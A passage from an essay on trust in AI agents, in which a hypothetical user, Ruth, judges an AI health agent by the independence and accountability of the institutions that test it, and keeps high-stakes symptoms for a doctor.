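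Anyone who relies on an institution has to judge the institution instead of the agent, as Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss trust based on an expert's opinion. O'Neill thinks non-experts can often do this from indirect signs, as shoppers do when they choose a computer by its brand and guarantee. Ruth can ask whether the institution has refused or suspended anyone, who pays it, and whether it would lose anything by being wrong. O'Neill also warns that many systems of accountability produce information that ordinary people can't use, and that box-ticking measures leave people "watching the boxes and not the patient". A 90-page audit report won't help Ruth, but she might be able to use a single page that lists what the agent may do, how often it missed urgent symptoms in tests, and who checked.

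Sometimes no institution has tested the agent, or the only one that did was working for the vendor. Ruth can still use it to move an appointment, because she can check the result and change it back. If her chest feels tight, she should call a doctor or an ambulance rather than rely on the agent.
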